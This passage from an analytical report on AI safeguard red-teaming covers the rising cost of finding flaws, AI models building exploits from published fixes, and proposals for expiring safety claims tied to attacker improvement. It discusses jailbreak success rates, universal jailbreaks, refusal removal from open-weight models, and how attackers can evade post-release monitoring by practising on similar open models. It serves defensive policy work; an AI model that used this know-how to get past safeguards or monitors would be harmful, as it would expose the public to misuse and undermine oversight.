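| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | Hour 430 | 1.6 |
| One third (Samba) | Hour 569 | 0.6 |

Doubling the chance adds only 100 hours of worthwhile testing, because the rate at which testers find weaknesses halves every 100 hours. But the earlier version of this example also had 100 hidden weaknesses, each of which the testers would find about once per million hours and a better-equipped attacker about once per thousand. Even if each weakness were certain to cost $350,000, another hour from the same testers would save only $35 on average, while the first hour from a searcher as good as that attacker would save $35,000. The developer should therefore stop paying the current testers and resume testing when a better searcher becomes available.

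### Each new flaw costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs to study how the cost of finding flaws grows. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws, but finding more flaws in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines for each additional flaw. They estimated the effect of extra machines by speeding up the clock on recorded runs and assumed that the machines could share results instantly, so real costs would be higher.

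Both results occur because flaws vary widely in how hard they are to find. With twice as many machines, the fuzzer finds each flaw twice as fast on average, but the only new flaws it finds in the same amount of time are the few that were slightly too hard before. If each doubling reveals one new flaw, a developer that has spent $20,000 must spend another $20,000 to find the next one. If finding a flaw is worth $20,000, the developer should stop at about that point.

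This helps a defender who searches first. In Böhme and Falk's hypothetical example, Google uses a hundred times as many machines as before, finds five new critical flaws, and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase in machines to find up to five more.

The law applies to a single fuzzer. It would also apply to a better searcher that found every flaw faster by the same factor, since this would be equivalent to adding machines. If each doubling reveals one flaw, a thousandfold increase in speed, or about ten doublings, would reveal about ten flaws. But AI models improve more at finding some flaws than others. Mozilla describes how AI analysis found a layout flaw in Firefox that fuzzers had missed for years. In Yang and colleagues' test, the newer model found 58 additional flaws without an exponential increase in cost.

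Returns still diminish for each generation of AI. When Yang and colleagues combined the results of eight models, the four weakest added only one flaw to those found by the four strongest, and 23 flaws remained unfound. The exponential rise in cost therefore seems to apply within a generation, and a better model can restart that rise from a lower cost. A developer that stops because the next flaw is too expensive to find should recalculate that cost when a new model appears.

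### Attacks built from published fixes

A fix protects users only once they install it, and until then, publishing it can lead attackers to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested this for the research organisation Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), using GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Mozilla had published fixes for Firefox before including them in a release. Using only what was public when each version came out, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user could lose files and saved passwords just by visiting a malicious web page.

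Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours. The whole Firefox project, including preparation and early tests, cost more than $100,000. Similar spending on attacks against Chrome produced nothing. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Keeping source code closed may not prevent such attacks. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows fixes without seeing the source code.

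Finding and fixing a flaw can temporarily increase risk. Suppose attackers have a 5.7% chance of discovering a flaw on their own this year, but a 10% chance of using its published fix to exploit it before users update. Fixing the flaw then raises this year's risk from 5.7% to 10%. It may still be worthwhile over a longer period, because an unrepaired flaw stays open and future attackers may find it more easily. If the developer can get the fix to users quickly enough to cut the 10% to 1%, fixing the flaw lowers risk even in the first year. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster.

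AI companies that run their own models can usually avoid this problem, because they can change a filter without publishing the fix.

### What else the money could buy

Even when another hour of search is worth more than it costs, the developer may get more from spending the money elsewhere. If known flaws are already waiting to be fixed, faster repair is the obvious choice. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by 22 May 2026 software maintainers had received 1,596 reports of flaws Mythos Preview found, but only 97 fixes had been completed. More than 90% of the findings that outside firms checked were real. Further finds would mostly have added to the backlog, which another engineer could have helped reduce.

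Monitoring and redesign can reduce the harm from weaknesses that nobody has found. At hour 315 in the example, the remaining weaknesses are expected to cost $72,000. If the developer has $50,000 to spend, another 100 hours of search would find half of these weaknesses and save $36,000, while monitoring that stops a quarter of successful attacks would save only $18,000.

The comparison changes if the safeguard also has the 100 hidden weaknesses, and a stronger attacker is almost certain to use one and cause a further $350,000 loss. Search still saves about $36,000, but monitoring now saves about $105,000. The monitoring figure assumes that the monitor works as well against unfamiliar attacks as against familiar ones, which the developer would need to test.

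Redesign has a similar advantage when it removes an entire route of attack. Mozilla did this by making certain built-in objects in Firefox unchangeable. Redesign may take longer than search and can make the product less useful, so the developer should also consider the added time and lost usefulness.

### When one success could be catastrophic

The release rules assign each remaining weakness its own cost and add up the costs. This makes sense for ordinary bugs, but if one successful attack causes most of the possible harm, the first few repairs may achieve almost nothing because the attacker can use another weakness. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* similarly argues that fixing one flaw matters if a product has six but hardly matters if it has 6,000.

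Suppose an attacker has a one-in-three chance of finding each of the 32 weaknesses in the example, and the first success causes a $10 million loss while later ones add nothing. Before testing, an attack is almost certain to succeed, and fixing a few weaknesses barely changes that. The first hour of testing therefore reduces the expected loss by only about $17, but it costs $500. A developer that stops as soon as an hour costs more than it saves would never begin. But the saving grows as fewer weaknesses remain, reaching about $25,500 an hour around hour 342. The best plan is to test until about hour 1,050, which costs $525,000 and cuts the chance of the loss to about 0.7%, provided that the testers can find all 32 weaknesses.

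Average cost is also a poor guide to losses that a company or society can't recover from. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster has the same average cost as a certain loss of $1 million, but savings on other products can't undo the disaster. The probability is hard to estimate, because much of the risk may come from weaknesses not included in the discovery curve. A developer that counts only its own losses will test too little if most of the harm falls on other people.

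For catastrophic harms, a developer should first set a limit on the acceptable chance that an attack succeeds, and use cost only to choose among plans that meet it. If no affordable plan meets the limit, more testing may not be worth the money, but the developer should then restrict or withhold the dangerous capability.

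## Should a safety claim expire?

A developer that stops testing goes on relying on the result for as long as its model is in use. An expiry condition limits how long it may do so. It is a date or event after which a safety claim no longer counts until someone renews it. The argument for attaching one to a red-teaming result has four steps:

1. The result applies to a stated searcher, such as a biologist with 40 hours and the best AI assistant of November 2026.
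2. Searchers improve.
3. The safeguard stays largely the same after release.
4. The result therefore becomes a worse guide to current attackers, even if nobody touches the product.

A safety claim expires when the tests behind it no longer support conclusions about current attackers. The test results remain true, so if 60 testers failed in November 2026, they will still have failed in 2030. An expired claim doesn't show that the safeguard has failed, since it may mean only that nobody has recent evidence that it works.

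### Do the steps hold?

A red-teaming result applies to the attackers who produced it, but some safety claims don't depend on attacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a "red teamed" case, the developer argues that attackers can't get past the safeguards. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. A better jailbreak doesn't weaken an inability case, but better ways of drawing out the model's abilities can. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

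There is strong evidence that searchers improve, both at finding software flaws and at attacking AI models. But this weakens a safety claim only if the attackers it names are among those who improve. When a company trains a better model that only its own staff can use, a claim about amateurs with little money doesn't weaken until amateurs can get similar help, for instance from an open-weight model whose refusals someone has trained away. Amateurs therefore probably improve in jumps, when someone releases a strong open model or publishes a jailbreak.

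The assumption that the safeguard stays the same is the weakest of the three for models that a company runs on its own servers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. Such updates may keep the safeguard ahead of attackers, but the old claim doesn't cover the updated version, which the testers never attacked. An update can also make a safeguard weaker. The developer therefore needs new evidence whenever the attackers or the safeguard change.

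Age can also count in a safeguard's favour. If thousands of people have attacked it for a year and the developer has found no successful attack, that is evidence that it is hard to break. The evidence is weaker if the developer was unlikely to notice a success, which may be the case if nobody was looking.

### A lifetime in numbers

The curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to attacks between AI models gives a rough lifetime for a claim. On that curve, each extra logit of attacker ability adds 1.73 to the logit of the attack success rate. The lifetime in years is therefore

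(logit of the tolerated rate − logit of the current rate) / (1.73 × attackers' yearly gain)

Suppose testers succeed on 2% of requests and the developer tolerates up to 10%. The logits are −3.89 and −2.20, a difference of 1.69, so attackers need to gain 1.69/1.73, or about 0.98 logits, to reach that limit. The claim lasts about two years if they gain 0.5 logits a year, and about one year if they gain 1.0. A gain of 0.5 would raise an attacker's model from 70% to 79% on an exam, and a gain of 1.0 would raise it from 70% to 86%.

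All of these inputs are uncertain. If the 2% comes from 4 successes in 200 requests, for example, its 95% interval runs from about 0.55% to 5%.

| True success rate today | Gain attackers need to reach 10% | Lifetime at 0.5 a year | Lifetime at 1.0 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 1.73 | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 2% | 0.98 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 5% | 0.43 | 10 months | 5 months |

Nobody has tested whether the slope of 1.73 holds for the best current models. If the true slope were twice as steep, every lifetime in the table would be half as long.

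The yearly gain is the least certain input. The figures of 0.5 and 1.0 are illustrative assumptions, and no study has measured the gain for people who attack safeguards. Exam scores also become a poor measure once models answer nearly everything correctly.

The formula also assumes steady progress. In Google DeepMind's prompt-injection experiment, moving from the best Flash model to Gemini 4 Argon raised the attack success rate against one target from 30% to 69%, or by 1.65 logits. On that scale, the increase is almost as large as the rise from 2% to 10%. A claim with a calculated lifetime of two years could therefore lapse on the day a stronger model is released.

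A cautious developer would plan for the five months in the bottom right of the table, even if its best guess were one or two years. It could also make the claim last longer by strengthening the safeguard. Halving a small success rate adds about 0.4 logits, or five to ten months at these speeds. But testers need about twice as many attempts to show that the rate is half as high.

### Dates, events and monitoring

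A developer can make a safety claim expire on a set date, after a specified outside event, or based on measurements of the running system.

| Expiry by | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 31 March 2027 | Nobody has to notice anything | It may fall long before or after attackers catch up |
| Event | Release of a much stronger open-weight model | It follows a cause of the risk | Secret advances go unnoticed |
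| Monitoring | Twice as many suspicious requests get past the first filter | It reflects attacks on the real system | The monitor may not recognise a new attack |

A developer can tie retesting to an event instead of a forecast date, which avoids the most doubtful part of the lifetime calculation. Suppose the testers' AI helper scored 80% on the exam. With a margin of 0.98 logits, attackers would reach the tolerated rate when they could get a helper that scored about 91%. The developer could promise to retest when any open-weight model reaches 87%, which is halfway through the margin in logits. This plan would still rely on the slope of 1.73.

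Other events are harder to define. Almost any jailbreak is new in some respect, so using "a new class of attack" as the trigger would leave the developer to decide what counts. A better trigger might be any published method that the testers did not use and that succeeds on more than an agreed share of a small, fixed set of requests. A confirmed break is clearer if the developer has said in advance how severe the break must be and who will confirm it.

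Clymer and colleagues propose monitoring safeguards after release by having the red team keep attacking them. Its members would follow social media and new jailbreaking methods as real users do, and could have months to look for weaknesses. The developer would also buy jailbreaks on the black market if their price fell below what an amateur might pay. The price would indicate how strong the safeguards are, but buying from criminals could raise legal problems and encourage more of them to look for jailbreaks.

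Monitoring works poorly against attackers who practise on a similar open-weight model and then send only a few requests to the developer's own service.

These conditions work best together, with the claim lapsing at whichever comes first. The date then covers advances that nobody noticed.

### Safety cases that keep changing

Clymer and colleagues' example safety case shows how a claim can be short-lived by design. The developer wants to show that an AI assistant doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a threshold. The attackers are amateurs with less than $30,000, and each must work for at least two weeks to have any chance of succeeding.

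The red team measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards for a given number of harmful requests. The developer adds that time to the time the project would take without safeguards. Suppose an amateur needs 100 answers and would use five a day, so the project would take 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the amateur needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. Experts estimate how many people would persist that long, which gives an estimate of the risk. If better AI later cuts the 40 days to 10, the project takes 30 days, and more people will persist to the end.

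The developer forecasts the risk one month ahead and keeps renewing the forecast. If the forecast risk is above the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because amateurs still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that needs one month to respond would have up to two months to notice the jailbreak.

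The three months depend on invented figures, and Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, although a well-publicised one might attract many more. The method also doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests, since the attack could be over before anyone responds.

As part of the case, the developer has to show that its red-teamers are on average more competent than the amateurs and have at least comparable resources. This claim is especially likely to expire. It may be easy to support at release, but a year later amateurs may have AI helpers better than anything the red team used, so the developer would have to keep re-equipping the team.

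*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a way to track such assumptions. The method comes from self-driving cars, where developers link parts of a safety argument to measurements of how the cars perform. When a measurement moves outside its limits, software flags every claim that depends on it, and people decide whether to revise the argument. An AI developer could link the claim about the red team's competence to the score of the best open-weight model. If a new model scored higher, the software would flag that claim and the conclusion it supports.

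Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on a template for a safety case about hacking abilities, so it is not yet clear how well the system would work for a released model. It should make known assumptions easier to check, since nobody would have to reread the whole argument after every change. But software can only flag an assumption that someone has written down and found a way to measure, so it would have no measurement for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined.

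### What companies and governments require

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. Anthropic got 100% and the South Korean company Naver 90% for how often they promised to test their models' capabilities, but seven companies got 10% or less. Naver had promised a test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

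The scores were lower on criteria more relevant to expiry. Ten of the 12 companies got 10% or less for tracking outside changes such as attackers' abilities. None got more than 10% for setting a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without such a standard, nobody can say when a claim about a safeguard has stopped being true. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than it promises.

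Several rules have changed or taken effect since then.

| Rule | Regular interval | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 3 to 6 months | It publishes a risk report on all its publicly available models |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | 6 months | It decides whether to update the report on its most capable models |
| Google, April 2026 | 1 year | It reviews the framework itself |
| EU code of practice | 6 months | Companies update reports on their most capable models, with exceptions |
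| California's SB 53 | 1 year | Large developers review their frameworks |

None of these rules sets a date by which a developer must attack an unchanged safeguard again.

Anthropic's policy comes closest, because its regular reports must cover how well the safeguards on its models work, including unchanged older models. Anthropic also promises to check continually for jailbreaks through red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't require one when attackers get a more capable model.

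OpenAI can skip its six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The argument for expiry is about this situation, where the product stays the same and attackers improve. OpenAI also promises an update whenever it has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". That could include a better attack, but the examples it gives are a change in the model's capabilities, a riskier use of the model and a serious incident. OpenAI records foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release "may no longer hold". If it published them with each system card, outsiders could see when one had occurred.

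These rules may soon change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, an older document that covers similar risks.

Google assesses safeguards before release, and its framework allows the company to update a safety case afterwards if monitoring reveals a problem. The framework sets no interval for retesting misuse safeguards.

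OpenAI's exception follows the EU's voluntary code, which excuses companies from the six-monthly update if a model has not changed. The code still requires continuous assessment. Companies must run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they may define by time, and a fuller assessment if the results call for it, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. One of the code's example reasons for updating early is a development that undermines earlier evaluations, which could include a new kind of attack. The code carries some legal weight because regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the EU's AI Act, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET explains.

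Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. The framework has to cover what will trigger an update, but each company chooses its own triggers. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by committing to less in its framework.

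### Certificates that name an attacker

Buyers of security products have long used claims that specify an attacker and expire. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, independent laboratories test products such as smart cards and firewalls, and national bodies certify them. The laboratory rates each possible attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A certificate shows that the laboratory found no workable attack within reach of an attacker at a given level, from basic to high. A product can pass even if the laboratory knows of attacks that require a more capable attacker.

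An attack becomes easier when the rare equipment it once needed becomes cheap, so a product can fall below its certified level without changing. Certificates therefore normally last five years. Under the EU's version of the scheme, a laboratory can also retest an unchanged product when the threats have changed, concentrating on the parts of the original test that the new threats affect. AI companies could copy this directly to avoid repeating an entire evaluation because of one new attack.

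Five years would be too long for a safety claim about an AI safeguard with a calculated lifetime of months or a few years. AI laboratories would also find it harder than smart-card specialists do to rate attackers. The specialists have a long record of attacks on similar chips, whereas an AI model released next month may change what an amateur can do.

A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product, so a customer who installs a security update may end up with an uncertified version. If every change to an AI system's filter ended its safety claim, developers would have a reason to delay repairs. A better rule would let them make urgent repairs at once and retest soon afterwards.

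### Objections

If a safety claim has no expiry date, people may go on citing it for years, so leaving the date out is also a choice about how long the claim lasts. Critics can fairly call any date arbitrary, because a safeguard is no weaker on 1 April than on 31 March. Clymer and colleagues call their own one-month period arbitrary. A developer can defend a date by showing the calculation behind it, and can replace it when better figures become available. The exact date matters less if events and monitoring can end the claim sooner.

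A more serious problem arises if renewal becomes routine. Anthropic originally promised to test its models' capabilities every three months. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it once finished three days late because its teams were improving the tests, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The extension was reasonable, because two careful tests a year may reveal more than four hurried ones, but it also shows how easily a company can move its own deadlines. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

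Renewing a safety claim is most likely to become a formality if the developer is allowed to reuse last year's attacks, which it has probably already blocked. Renewal should therefore require a new search for attacks by the best red-teamer available at the time, preferably one from outside the company.

Expiry could also put careful developers at a disadvantage. A company that publishes a precise claim with an end date may have to announce that the claim has lapsed, while a rival that says only that its model is "extensively red-teamed" has nothing to withdraw. In a related argument about pausing, Anthropic says that if one developer stops to add protections while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

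Customers and regulators could treat a safety claim with no date as already out of date. Laws that apply to every large developer would help more, because no company could then gain by staying vague. Renewing a claim need not take the same amount of work for every model. The speaker in FAR.AI's *The EU Code of Practice* explains that if a developer shows its strongest model is safe and gives its smaller models similar protections, the code requires little extra work on the smaller ones. For jailbreaks, this makes sense only if the smaller models resist them about as well as the strongest one does, which a short test could check.

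Very cautious expiry conditions also have drawbacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. If claims lapse every few weeks and the retests never find anything, staff will probably stop taking lapses seriously.

When Google assesses a model's risk, it considers what other public models can do and how well they are protected. A powerful open-weight model could make a safeguard easier to break, which would make the old safety claim less reliable. But it could also give attackers the same dangerous help directly, so the claim would matter less. This is a good reason to reassess the risk before spending heavily on the safeguard, but not to drop the safeguard automatically, because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, companies that measure themselves against one another can all lower their standards together.

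### Models that nobody can recall

Expiry seems least useful for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't restrict access, update the filters or withdraw the copies. Attackers also don't need to wait for better jailbreaks. Google notes that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove any safeguards, as Panfilov and colleagues did with the refusals of their open models.

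A developer should therefore settle the question before release. If the model would be dangerous without safeguards, the developer can't rely on a red-teaming claim that expires after six months, because copies of the model will last much longer. The developer needs an inability case that allows for later training and better tools, or an argument that society can withstand the misuse. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their example, but mention the argument that such models could offset their dangers by helping society become more resilient.

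An expiry condition can still be useful as a warning. Suppose a developer released a model because it could not help an amateur make a weapon, and two years later someone finds a cheap way to train it to do so. The developer can't take the model back, but it can warn governments and the companies that screen orders for dangerous materials. It can also stop citing the old claim and hold back its next model. The warning protects people from the copies already in circulation only if someone else is ready to act on it.

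### After a lapse

The developer should announce in advance what it will do if a safety claim lapses, and its response should depend on why the claim lapsed. If the expiry date has passed without any sign of trouble, the developer can keep the service running and retest within a short grace period. A confirmed serious break is direct evidence against the safeguard, so the developer should act at once, for example by making the filters stricter, limiting the most dangerous subjects to verified users, or switching off the affected capability.

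The length of the grace period depends on how quickly an attack can lead to harm. A month may be short enough if an attacker needs several more months of laboratory work, but it is much too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause a disaster in days. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers hold drills before release, so they know how fast they can respond.

If the system fails the retest, or the grace period ends without one, the developer should restrict the dangerous capability until it has new evidence. It can keep other uses available, for example by blocking questions about pathogens while still letting people use the model to write letters.

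Developers should also publish each lapse, with its date, its cause and the result of the retest. Over several years, these records would show how long safeguards last against improving attackers. Later developers could then use a measured rate of decline instead of the assumed 0.5 or 1.0 logits a year.
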